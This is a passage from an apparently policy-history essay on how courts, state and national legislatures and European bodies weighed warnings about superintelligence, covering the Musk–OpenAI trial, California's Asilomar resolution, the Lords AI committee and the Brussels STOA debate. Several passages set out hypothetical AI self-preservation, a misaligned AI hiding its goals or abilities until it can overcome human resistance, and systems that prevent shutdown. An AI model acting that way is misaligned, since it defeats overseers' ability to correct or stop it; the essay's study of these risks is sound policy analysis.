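Savitt suggested that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge. Musk testified that people building AGI should be free from the need to make money, but later acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023, was for-profit. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made a point similar to Savitt's when she told the parties not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity during the trial. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes her as saying that people don't want to put humanity's future "into Mr. Musk's hands".

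According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. The case produced much of the best evidence about Musk's motives, but the court did not test his warning because of the judge's restriction.

### What the states did

In the years after the meeting, no state appears to have set up the kind of agency Musk had described. A few took something like the first step he had proposed, though there is no sign that he prompted them. Vermont created a temporary task force on AI in 2018, and Alabama and New York set up study commissions in 2019.

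California went furthest in endorsing the ideas behind his warning. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, on the California coast, where they agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the principles in April 2018. He told Techwire that AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". He also noted that Musk and Stephen Hawking had endorsed the principles, and that the heads of AI at Google, Apple and Facebook had signed them. Facebook's chief executive, however, was dismissing fears of the catastrophic risks that the principles addressed.

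Most of the principles deal with research, ethics and the effects of AI on society. The last five concern "longer-term issues", and they are surprisingly direct in the text of the resolution, California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018):

- People should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it with matching care.
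- Efforts to reduce catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact.
- Systems that improve or copy themselves, and could do so rapidly, need strict safety and control measures.
- Superintelligence should serve all of humanity and not one state or organisation.

An earlier principle says that the goals of highly autonomous systems should align with human values. California's lawmakers therefore endorsed more of Bostrom's argument than the Commons committee had, since the committee left general AI out of its conclusions. The resolution had 73 sponsors from both parties, and the State Senate adopted it by 39 votes to none on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018).

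The California resolution was easy to vote for because it required nothing of anyone outside the legislature. A concurrent resolution needs the approval of both houses, but it only expresses their opinion and has no legal force, according to Capitol Weekly. It also does not go to the governor, so the Future of Life Institute's headline, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), overstated what had happened. The resolution described the principles as "guiding values" for AI and public policy. Its only instruction was for a clerk to send copies to Kiley. It did not define "strict safety and control measures" or ask any official to do so.

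Lawmakers tried to pass another such resolution in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject. A staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), called the new resolution virtually identical to the old one. It mentioned that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had just signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but said that the resolution did "not speak specifically to the existential threat". This is hard to reconcile with the principle on existential risks, which the analysis reprinted.

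The related bills that the staff listed dealt with more immediate concerns, such as inventorying the automated systems that state agencies used to make important decisions. One bill, which had stalled in the Senate, would have created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, but only to guide state agencies' use of the technology. The Assembly passed the new resolution by 74 votes to none that August. Plural's *ACR 96* (2023) lists the resolution's referral to a Senate committee nine days later as the last step.

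## The House of Lords inquiry into AI, 2017–2018

The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017, eight weeks after the Commons inquiry closed. On 19 July, its 13 members asked for written evidence. The same day, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Bostrom and three other speakers addressed a parliamentary group on how to make AI safe. He explained the danger much more fully to the group than to the committee.

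### The parliamentary group

All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are informal associations of MPs and peers who share an interest. They have no official powers, and ministers do not have to reply to them. The APPG for future generations held this meeting with the APPG on AI, whose co-chair, Lord Clement-Jones, also chaired the new Lords committee. Martin Rees, the astronomer and peer who helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), chaired the discussion.

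The meeting's published date is probably a year too early. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who spoke on the panel, posted her speech in July 2018. In it, she thanks another speaker for discussing a report on malicious uses of AI that came out in February 2018. She also disagrees with a remark Barack Obama made that week, apparently in a lecture on 17 July 2018. If the meeting took place in 2018, the Lords committee had already published its report and could not have used the speakers' remarks.

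Edward Felten, who had run the White House consultation in 2016, spoke first. He expected AI systems to stay narrow, each good at one kind of task, and to improve steadily without an intelligence explosion. He thought people might lose control of machines by making them too complicated to understand or secure, but he did not expect machines to seize control. He was more worried about people using AI to attack or oppress each other. He expected a series of small shocks, which would let governments experiment and learn from their mistakes. Bostrom disagrees most with this last point, because he thinks people may not get a second attempt at controlling a superintelligence.

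When his turn came, Bostrom said there was a very real chance of a general AI superior to humans within a few decades, and that people who thought it unlikely should still not ignore the risk. He pointed out that deep learning systems learn from raw data, so programmers no longer have to break each problem into parts and write rules for every part. He gave the audience three problems to work on:

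- Control: if people make algorithms arbitrarily powerful and cannot control them, it is "virtually certain" that the systems will harm humanity sooner or later. He said researchers needed much more money for this.
- Coordination: countries and companies might race each other to build AI, as countries had raced to build weapons.
- Digital minds: people might mistreat AI systems that deserve moral protection, as many people think lab mice do. Nobody had criteria for deciding when to start worrying about this.

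For anyone who accepted Bostrom's argument, the most practical advice of the evening came from Shahar Avin of CSER, who told the group where governments might intervene. He thought algorithms were hard to regulate because ideas spread. Hardware was easier, because some countries have far more computing power than others and can control how people use it, but governments knew very little about who was using it for what. He said they could also regulate data or teach AI engineers more about risk.

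### Bryson's objections

Bryson agreed with Felten that a runaway "singularity" was very unlikely, but for a different reason. She argued that intelligence is a physical process, which turns perception into action and uses up time, energy and space. To find the right action, a system has to search through possible plans, and their number grows very quickly:

number of plans = (options at each step)^(number of steps)

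With 100 options at each step, there are 10,000 possible two-step plans and 100 billion billion ten-step plans. Using many processors at once saves time but not energy. Bryson concluded that omniscience was "not a real threat" and that no single algorithm could solve all of AI.

This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, but Bostrom's case does not depend on one. People face the same explosion of possibilities and are still the dominant species, so a machine would only have to search better than people do. Bostrom spoke after Bryson and, by her account, gave the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned to play Go better than any human, although the game has far too many positions for a computer to check them all. She reported him as saying that this showed exponential progress and a way around the difficulty she had described.

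Bryson had no chance to reply, so she listed two corrections on her blog. The first was that progress at Go had been linear. Felten and Miles Brundage had both shown graphs from which people could have predicted, to within a few months, when a program would overtake humans. She thought people were surprised because they ignored the steady improvement until it passed their own level. She also doubted that AlphaGo's methods would work as well on problems not designed to be fun for humans. Most importantly, she said, nobody was going to collect every human skill in one system and give it "the same motivations that apes have".

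Bryson's account of Go counts against a sudden explosion, but it isn't very reassuring. If people ignore steady progress until a machine overtakes them, they could do the same with more dangerous abilities. Bostrom's argument about self-preservation also doesn't depend on an AI having an ape's motives. Her doubt that anyone would need to put all those skills in one system was better founded. It is close to Eric Drexler's case for specialised AI services, though companies have since combined a great many skills in single models.

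Her second correction concerned Bostrom's statement that people had taken AI safety seriously for about five years, at a few places such as Oxford and Berkeley. Bryson wrote that this was false and "drives me insane", because engineers had worked on software safety for decades. Her own doctorate, defended in 2001, was on engineering human-like AI that works in real time.

She was right that the older field existed, and Bostrom's remark could have left politicians thinking they had nobody else to consult. He was talking about a narrower problem, though: how to control a system that might outwit its operators. Engineers who check aircraft software do not expect it to work against them. But much of what they know, such as how to test a system and limit the damage when it fails, would be useful for both problems.

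Bryson wanted lawmakers to keep people and companies responsible for their AI products. She argued that courts can punish people but not machines, and that letting a company escape liability for a system it can't predict rewards bad engineering. Someone who shared Bostrom's fears could also support this, although damages could not compensate anyone after human extinction.

### Bostrom before the committee, October 2017

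The Lords committee held its first evidence session on 10 October 2017. Bostrom appeared with Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who was finishing a review of the AI industry for the government, and Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford.

According to the House of Lords transcript, Clement-Jones began by asking about the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". Bostrom listed applications: research on how intelligence works, better search engines and advertising, perhaps self-driving cars, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall said most of his examples were "pretty negative" and raised the benefits to health. Asked what was holding AI back, Bostrom said it was good at recognising patterns but had very little common sense or understanding of language. He called it an open question how much that would change in ten years.

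Viscount Ridley, a science writer, then asked Wooldridge what he had meant when he wrote to the committee that there had been essentially no progress towards general AI. Wooldridge said that general AI was the Hollywood dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one they were having. He called the goal "nebulous" and said it was "not in sight", but did not say it was impossible. Within about five years of the hearing, chatbots could hold such conversations, whether or not they were conscious.

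Wooldridge's definition made the question seem much less relevant to Bostrom's concerns than it was, since Bostrom's argument does not depend on consciousness. Bostrom soon had a good opportunity to point this out. Lord Giddens, who had asked him about *Superintelligence* at the Lords hearing in 2014, was also on this committee. Giddens doubted that AI could ever master meaning, and cited the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Wooldridge suggested that Bostrom might have something to say, and Clement-Jones told him to "treat this as a seminar".

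Bostrom said that in older AI a symbol might stand for an apple, but the computer could not recognise one. A newer system learns what apples look like from pictures and can connect this to the actions of a robot that handles them. This was a sensible reply to Giddens, since it suggests how a machine's symbols might come to be about something. But Bostrom did not add that a system could be very capable, and so dangerous, whether or not it understood anything in Searle's sense.

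For most of the session he advised on industrial strategy. He said that Canada's government had put 125 million Canadian dollars into a national AI strategy, and that Britain risked losing its lead unless it made AI a similar priority. He thought AI might not be the main cause of job losses over ten years, so ministers should have a general employment policy. He advised the NHS to worry less about making money from its health records and more about using them to improve care. He did not repeat the doubt he had expressed to the Lords in 2014 that faster progress in computing might not be desirable at all.

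Bostrom came closest to his usual subject when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation. He agreed with Wooldridge, who opposed a general AI law, then mentioned "more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds". He said it might not be too early to commit to using AI for the common good, and that the transition to machine intelligence should benefit all of humanity, not one company or nation. He added that this was not relevant to the AI systems of the day and that he wasn't proposing a law for the following year.

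Ridley returned to the long term by reading from the written evidence of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The institute had suggested that Britain signal its leadership by committing itself to developing AI "for the common good". Ridley asked whether Britain could settle the ethics first, as it had with the Warnock report. Bostrom said "not exactly", because he did not think anyone could work out all the ethics of AI and put them in place. He preferred that Britain "occupy the moral high ground", which would also attract researchers who wanted to work for responsible employers. His objection was reasonable, but it left the peers with only an aspiration, whereas FHI and its allies had proposed an institution to MPs the year before, a "Warnock-Style" commission.

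Wooldridge, the sceptic, described a £20 drone that could fly around London and blow up when it recognised a human. It would carry explosives, a camera and a tiny computer, and he said a good master's student could already build one. Russell's *Slaughterbots* showed much the same weapon a month later.

With about two minutes left, Clement-Jones asked each witness for the most important thing to do. Bostrom suggested learning from Canada, making government data easier to use responsibly, hiring people in the public sector who understood AI, and giving Britain a lead "in the moral space". He never raised loss of control during the session. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) remarked that he "didn't go into the risks". That is true of existential risk, but he had mentioned surveillance and weapons.

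The committee's questions partly explain this. They were about the next decade, data, jobs and British competitiveness, and Bostrom did not expect superintelligence within ten years. But the Bishop, Ridley and especially Giddens gave him opportunities to explain why he ran an institute on humanity's future. In his answers to them, he did not mention the control problem, which takes up much of his book.

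In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge recalls wanting to be enthusiastic but measured, and to dispel "some of the crazier ideas circulating". He also says he saw no path to conscious machines, a stronger claim than the one he made to the peers. The committee heard an argument from the three witnesses for setting aside general AI, but none for worrying about it.

### What the researchers wrote and what they said in person

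The researchers were more forthcoming in writing. The Entrepreneurs Network described FHI's submission as explicit about long-term safety. It noted that the institute had offered to help with policy on the subject, and thought the peers should have accepted the offer.

CSER's submission included a section on catastrophic risk. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) summarises the submission in three parts. Simon Beard and his colleagues first discussed the benefits of AI and argued that the committee should care about who received them as well as how large they were. They then used the committee's question about ethics to discuss how future advances might cause a catastrophe. Finally, they considered what governments could do, and warned that intervention might make the problem worse as well as better. This warning resembles the Machine Intelligence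 Research Institute's advice to the White House against broad regulation.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence sent its own submission, written mostly by its director, Stephen Cave. Beard notes that CSER staff contributed to this submission and that a Leverhulme researcher contributed to CSER's. The committee therefore received separate documents from closely connected people, as the MPs had in 2016.

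Six of the peers met both Cambridge centres on 16 November 2017. According to the notes in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), Huw Price explained that the Leverhulme Centre had to cover both short-term and long-term issues. His colleague Sarah Dillon, who studied stories about AI, said the real problem was incompetent systems, or systems whose values were not sufficiently aligned with society's, rather than malevolent machines. Her description of misalignment corrected the picture from *The Terminator* that had distracted the MPs.

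During the visit, three CSER researchers talked about "bad actors" instead. They warned that hackers could use AI to write personalised attacks on a much larger scale, and that countries might start an arms race. They wanted cooperation but were not optimistic about international restrictions. The notes contain nothing about the catastrophic risks of advanced AI that their centre had written about roughly a month earlier. Misuse was an easier subject for legislators, who already had laws on hacking, and CSER was studying it with FHI and OpenAI at the time.

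### What the committee concluded

The committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018, after receiving 223 written submissions and questioning 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. In the summary, the peers said that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities", but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

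The committee dismissed Bostrom's argument without setting it out. Early in the report, it explained that "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow systems unless otherwise stated, because these had made so much progress and would probably affect people most. It wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, citing Wooldridge's written evidence.

Here the two meanings of general AI became confused. Wooldridge had told the committee that by general AI he meant conscious machines. The peers defined it as a machine with all the intellectual capacities of a human, or one that could "simulate convincingly" those capacities. A machine could meet that definition without being conscious, so limited progress towards consciousness would not show that progress towards general AI was also limited. The peers may have missed this because nobody at the October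 session had challenged Wooldridge's definition.

The committee had also heard a rather different account from DeepMind when eight members visited the company in September 2017 and met its co-founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to the committee's note of the visit, the company's aims included building the first general-purpose learning machine that could adapt to any task. The note also records that AI was in its infancy and that nobody could fully comprehend what future systems would be able to do. The company's ambition was a reason to discuss what would happen if it succeeded, though not proof that it would. DeepMind was worried that governments would regulate too early.

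The peers returned to superintelligence in the chapter on public attitudes. They reported complaints that Hollywood and the press had frightened people about such "threats which are still remote" and distracted them from more immediate problems. They cited submissions by the academic John Naughton and by Toby Walsh, who had called Musk's warning to the governors alarmist. Some witnesses feared that the public might turn against AI as it had against genetically modified crops.

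The committee noted that researchers had also exaggerated what AI could do, sometimes to win grants, and recommended that ministers explain the risks rather than try to promote "an entirely positive view". But the chapter on risks covered legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, and had no section on losing control of advanced AI.

The network had more success in raising concerns about misuse. The committee cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the February 2018 report by FHI, CSER, OpenAI and others, to support its description of AI-written scam emails. It recommended requiring grant applicants to show that they had considered how others might misuse their research. It also wanted ministers to convene a global summit on norms for AI, where governments could have discussed Bostrom's concern about international races. The committee agreed with Bostrom and Wooldridge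 that a law specific to AI was not yet appropriate. It proposed five ethical principles and left enforcement to existing regulators.

The Entrepreneurs Network complained the next day that the Lords might be "missing the existential risk in the room". It cited a survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. A few dozen were certain that this would happen before 2050. A 45-year forecast is consistent with a remote danger, but not with the committee's implication that the danger wasn't real. The piece suggested that the peers talk to their colleague Lord Rees.

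### The government's reply

In their 27 June covering letter to the government's response, the ministers Gyimah and James (2018) welcomed the report as "well-informed". UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced the response the next day and said that a debate in the Lords would follow.

Ministers had little reason to discuss superintelligence, since the committee had not asked them to do anything about it. *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) covers public trust, data, bias, investment, skills and visas in its answers to the first 30 recommendations. In response to the advice about explaining risks, ministers promised to work towards "a more constructive narrative around AI". This was closer to what the worried AI companies wanted than to what the peers had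 recommended.

The UK Government was more resistant when the committee proposed a real restriction. The peers had written that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, and they accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. The government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter people from using AI in health care and so deprive patients of its benefits. The health department worried that the recommendation was too broad and would interfere with work already under way.

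The peers were concerned with unfair or mistaken decisions about individuals rather than with superintelligence. But their rule would have made companies understand a system before relying on it, and people worried about controlling AI would want that too. The government's objection had some force, because a diagnostic tool that saves lives may be worth using before anyone can explain it. The objection also shows how hard it would have been to persuade ministers to delay a useful technology because of a danger nobody had yet seen.

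### The debate and the follow-up

The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. Clement-Jones opened the debate by praising the "high degree of unanimity" his committee had achieved over nine months (Clement-Jones, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). The minister's reply covered the government's AI review, its industrial strategy and its June response (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018).

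Rees also spoke, but he did not raise the omission that the Entrepreneurs Network had hoped he would. He called the report "timely and balanced". Most of his speech in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* is about privacy, fake videos, cyberattacks, jobs, and people's right to an explanation when a machine's decision sends them to prison or denies them credit. He spent longest on jobs. He wanted the government to tax the wealth that AI created and use it to employ many more carers for the old, the young and the sick, and he asked the minister whether robots' earnings could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare.

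Rees turned to more advanced AI only near the end. Machines learn games by playing millions of them, he said, but they can't observe millions of human lives at that speed. If this barrier were ever overcome, "and perhaps it never will be", machines' much faster thoughts and reactions could give them advantages over people. He noted that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, had made the company's staff more optimistic about the speed of progress, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time. Rees did not side with either view.

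A co-founder of a centre for studying existential risk had therefore spoken about AI to the full House without mentioning extinction. The committee's report may have influenced him, since speakers in such debates usually discuss the report being debated. He may also have been unsure. But any minister checking whether experts on extreme risks objected to the word "mundane" would have concluded that they did not.

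Two years later the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the other committees, followed up on the recommendations. On 14 October 2020 it heard again from Hall and Wooldridge, and also from the economist Daniel Susskind, but not from Bostrom. Clement-Jones repeated his opening question of 2017, this time about the next five years. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) records Hall's answer that the biggest risk was Britain losing momentum. Susskind worried about privacy after the pandemic's emergency measures, and about automation during a recession.

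Wooldridge said he stood by his 2017 predictions. He named data abuse as the main risk, followed by complacency. A program may seem to be doing the right thing, he said, but the technology is "really brittle", and people who stop using their own judgment are taking a huge risk. Bostrom also thinks that good behaviour in tests proves little, but he worries about systems that are too capable rather than, as Wooldridge did, not capable enough.

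Wooldridge also reminded the peers that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, had said in 2016 that hospitals might as well stop training radiologists. Wooldridge doubted that any radiologist had lost a job to AI since then. His example was a fair warning about confident forecasts, and it probably made the committee less inclined to look for dramatic ones.

*AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, the follow-up report, came out that December. The title referred to Britain's policies, not to the brittle software Wooldridge had described. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, the peers wanted better coordination of AI policy across government and said it was time to move on from deciding what the ethics of AI should be. In the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, published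 in February 2021, ministers said they took the warning about complacency seriously.

Some peers now use much stronger language. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax opened a debate by asking ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction". He feared they might have only about five years to do it (House of Lords, 2026). In another debate three weeks later, a speaker cited a warning from Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, builds some of the world's most capable AI, to support the case for urgency (Parallel Parliament).

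## Hearings and consultations in continental Europe, 2016–2022

On 15 December 2016, ten months before Bostrom spoke to the Lords committee, two members of the French parliament met three of his colleagues in Oxford. In October 2017, the European Parliament's technology assessment panel held a public debate in Brussels, where one speaker explained the argument about superintelligence in full and two others argued against it. Neither the French parliamentarians nor the Lords committee had arranged such an exchange.

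### The French inquiry

In February 2016, the French Senate's economic affairs committee asked OPECST, the parliamentary office that studies science and technology for both houses, to look into AI. The office unanimously adopted the resulting report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), on 14 March 2017. Claude de Ganay was a centre-right deputy and Dominique Gillot a Socialist senator.

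De Ganay and Gillot met privately with Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and with Huw Price in Cambridge the next day. In January they met Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston, a day or two after calling on Ted Cruz in Washington. According to a footnote in their report, they also met Bostrom, although he is missing from their list of people seen in Oxford. About 30 people spoke at the inquiry's public hearing in the French Senate that January, including French researchers, officials, and representatives of Google and Facebook, but nobody from FHI, FLI or the Cambridge centres spoke.

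The two rapporteurs accepted that it made no sense to deny that human-level AI was possible. They wrote in a heading that the "singularity", their term for the moment when AI reaches that level, could be a risk in the long term, and they quoted Armstrong's warning that it might arrive sooner than expected. But they thought nobody could show scientifically when it would happen, and they called theories of the singularity a dystopian prophecy.

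This was fair to some of the prophets, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom they cited. He gave specific years for such milestones, including 2020 for computers with the processing capacity of a human brain. But not knowing the date is no reason to assume it is far off. Kurzweil was also an odd choice as the main "propagator" of existential risk, since he is best known for looking forward to the singularity.

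They also argued that human intelligence involves emotions and a body and cannot be reduced to calculation. They found John Searle's Chinese room argument persuasive, as Lord Giddens later did, and pointed out that DeepMind's Go program could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. Those limits were a good reason to doubt that superintelligence was close, but Searle's argument was not an answer to Bostrom in either Paris or the Lords.

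The official English summary, de Ganay and Gillot's *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, calls the long-term threat "uncertain" and its imminence "just a fantasy". It also says "no scientific basis or serious argument" supported the January 2015 open letter on AI research priorities. The letter was short, but FLI had published it with a much longer paper by Russell and others on the research problems it referred to.

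The rapporteurs made 15 proposals, including avoiding heavy legal constraints on research, drawing up a charter for AI and robotics, and setting up a national institute to lead public debate on ethics. The last proposal was to be vigilant about "extravagant and alarmist uses" of the idea of AI. Yet the rapporteurs had also written that nobody had a satisfactory theory of why deep learning worked, and they asked for basic research to make it more transparent, which researchers worried about control also wanted.

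### Pinker's keynote

María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal member of the European Parliament, asked its Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) panel to hold a debate on whether people could be optimistic about AI. Parliament had voted in February 2017 for recommendations on civil law and robotics. She wrote that many members had probably first heard then of ideas such as "electronic personality" for robots.

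The debate took place on 19 October 2017, nine days after Bostrom's session with the Lords. It was a workshop, so nobody had to respond to it. According to *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017), the psychologist Steven Pinker opened with a lecture on measurements of human wellbeing, which he thought gave every reason for optimism about the future in general. Four panellists then discussed AI: the computer scientist Peter Bentley, the statistician Olle Häggström, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, and Brundage.

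Pinker also argued that people should not take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously or discuss it publicly. Häggström (2017), in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, a blog post, gave his reasons and answered them:

- People already worry about nuclear war and climate change, and another threat might make them give up. Häggström replied that this is a bad reason to ignore a danger if it is real, and that someone who values the Enlightenment as much as Pinker does should want to find out whether it is.
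- The millennium bug did not cause a catastrophe, and people who warn about AI may be competing for status and grants. Häggström compared this to the arguments of people who deny climate change, though he granted that the evidence for climate risk was much more solid.
- Nobody would be stupid enough to program a machine with bad goals, or to preserve itself at all costs. Häggström had explained about 20 minutes earlier why a machine might try to preserve itself without anyone programming it to.
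- The superintelligence in these scenarios has a typically male psychology, and a real one could just as well be compassionate. Häggström thought sex was about as relevant to AI as it is to planets.

Häggström was not a neutral reporter, and he complained that Bentley had interrupted people and made faces while they spoke. But the panellists later wrote up their arguments at length, and STOA published them in March 2018 as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), a collection of four "opinion pieces". Parliament also issued the collection in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018).

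### Bentley and Häggström on whether it can happen

Bentley, who taught at University College London, said at the meeting that superintelligence would not emerge and that it was irrational even to imagine it. He gave three "laws" of AI in his essay to explain why.

His first claim was that intelligence grows only in response to challenges. By this reasoning, a police system that reads number plates will never learn anything else, even if it can modify itself, unless someone gives it a harder problem and rewards it for succeeding. He concluded that no AI could escape its makers' control. But developers have strong commercial reasons to keep setting harder problems, and a system can sometimes set its own. That week DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did.

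Bentley's second law is that each kind of problem needs its own structure. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no algorithm beats all the others on every problem. The theorem is correct, but it averages over all possible problems, most of which are patternless noise that nobody needs to solve. Real problems have a lot in common. Häggström's counterexample was the human brain, which can handle chess, cooking and conversation. Bentley replied in effect that the brain uses many structures, each for a different sub-problem. If so, an AI could combine many structures too, though Bentley was right that nobody in 2017 knew how to build such an AI.

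The third law is about testing. Suppose an AI sorts objects by their features:

kinds of object = (values each feature can take)^(number of features)

Bentley argued that engineers must test a system on every variation of its problem, so testing time could grow exponentially and eventually limit how intelligent a reliable AI can be. If objects differ only in colour, and there are ten possible colours, the system can meet ten kinds of object. Two such features give 100 kinds, and 100 features give 10^100. Joanna Bryson used similar arithmetic in London to argue against the idea of an all-knowing machine.

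Nobody tests human drivers on 10^100 objects either, but Bentley answered that evolution had done the testing for us over billions of years. His law limits how far people can trust a system, but it doesn't limit how capable the system can become. If engineers can't test a powerful AI properly, that is a reason to worry about it. Bentley quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who found it hard to see why anyone would install such systems widely without a lot of testing, but a company that is losing a race might do so.

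Bentley was more convincing about hype. In 1961 Claude Shannon, one of the founders of computer science, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Bentley thought the more recent 45-year forecast, which the Entrepreneurs Network later cited against the Lords, would prove just as inaccurate. He wrote that predictions are almost always completely wrong, even when the world's experts make them. This is hard to reconcile with his own certainty that there would be no superintelligence. He wanted politicians to work on safety tests for each critical use of AI, such as new driving exams for people who own self-driving cars. This was a sensible proposal that someone who disagreed with him about everything else could support.

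Häggström, who taught at Chalmers University in Sweden, claimed much less. He wrote that if the mind is a physical process, evolution is unlikely to have made the human brain the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter. He thought that a better arrangement probably exists and that a computer could probably simulate it, but that no one knew how hard it would be to find. He cited Bostrom and Müller's survey, which Price had also cited to the MPs, and said that superintelligence might come within decades, within centuries or never.

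He also answered Bentley's appeal to experience with an argument borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky. AI developers find that every advance takes hard work and that today's systems are stupid in many ways. They would probably say the same five years or one year before a breakthrough, so their experience is little evidence of when one will happen.

Häggström went further in a blog post eight days after the debate, *On Tegmark's Life 3.0*. He wrote that he had been "quietly wondering" what evidence there was that the breakthrough would *not* come within a few years. He suggested that people who discuss such a strange subject may say it is unlikely to happen soon because this makes them sound sober. He was more careful in the essay for Parliament, where he said the reason to start work was not that superintelligence was probably imminent, and mentioned Yudkowsky's essay in brackets.

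### Häggström on the danger

Pinker disputed Häggström's second step, which concerned what a superintelligence would do. Häggström described a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its engineers, more or less by accident, make it able to improve itself, and it turns the planet into paperclips. He stressed that this was a caricature and that nobody was afraid of literal paperclips.

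He then set out Bostrom's two theses, which Bostrom had not explained to the Lords. In his best passage, he argued that a clever machine would not give up a silly goal just because it was clever. If the paperclip AI considered switching to protecting ecosystems, it would judge that choice by the goal it already had. Keeping that goal would lead to more paperclips, so the AI would keep it. People would therefore have to give the AI a good goal before it became powerful. They would need to solve the technical problem of how to load a goal into a machine and the ethical problem of whose values to choose and who decides. If superintelligence was decades away, the work might take that long.

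Häggström admitted that this theory was not a mathematical theorem and might need revising. It assumes that an advanced AI would be a single agent pursuing a fixed goal, an assumption Eric Drexler had reason to doubt. The theory is also hard to test, since a misaligned AI might hide its goal or its abilities until it could overcome human resistance. The philosopher John Danaher had pointed out an uncomfortable consequence, which Häggström noted on his blog: it is not obvious what evidence anyone has that such a machine doesn't already exist.

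He showed that the risk was plausible, which was all he claimed, but he did not ask Parliament to do anything specific. A member convinced by his essay would have known that alignment mattered but not whether to fund it, regulate companies or wait.

### Brundage's conditions

Brundage worked for Bostrom's institute, yet his essay is the most optimistic of the four. Brundage begins *Scaling Up Humanity* (2018) by noting that some experts thought AI was likely to be extremely harmful, "even risking human extinction". But he thought people had written much more about the dangers than about exactly how AI might do good in the long run. He hoped AI would speed up work such as scientific research, help people cooperate, and let them live well without having to work.

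His optimism depended on people solving the control problem, which he called essential for more powerful systems to be good for society. It also depended on them avoiding dangerous races and too much concentration of power and wealth. He thought extreme problems, such as systems that could prevent people from turning them off, were unlikely with the AI of the time. He assumed all these conditions were met and spent most of the essay on what might follow. This was a legitimate exercise, and he said plainly that it wasn't a forecast, but most of the disagreement in Brussels was about whether the conditions were necessary or achievable.

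His section on cooperation was the most original. Countries often fail to agree on arms control because each fears that the others will cheat. AI could analyse far more information than human inspectors can, and cheap drones could extend its reach. Inspectors could audit the AI's code to make sure officials saw only the data they were entitled to see. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, might keep the raw data hidden even from the AI.

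Brundage acknowledged that governments abuse surveillance, and warned that AI could help create a stable authoritarian state. Auditing the code would not settle who decides what the system looks for. Countries would also need a safety agreement before they built very powerful AI, but might not have the AI that could police that agreement until afterwards.

### Metzinger's charter

Metzinger, of the University of Mainz, was the only one of the four to give the European Union a list of recommendations. At a debate reported by CSaP, a science policy centre at Cambridge, he said that the possibility of superhuman intelligence by 2070 was very different from the likelier prospect of a huge rise in unemployment in 2030, and that governments should deal with both, but in different ways.

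He made 15 recommendations. The main one was a European charter on AI, to be followed by a global one with binding safety rules. If only some countries had strict rules, he argued, companies would move their research to the others, much as they move profits to avoid tax. He also wanted the EU to:

- ban research on offensive autonomous weapons on its territory;
- ban research that aimed to create artificial consciousness or risked doing so;
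- investigate a basic income;
- find ways to make new rules much faster.

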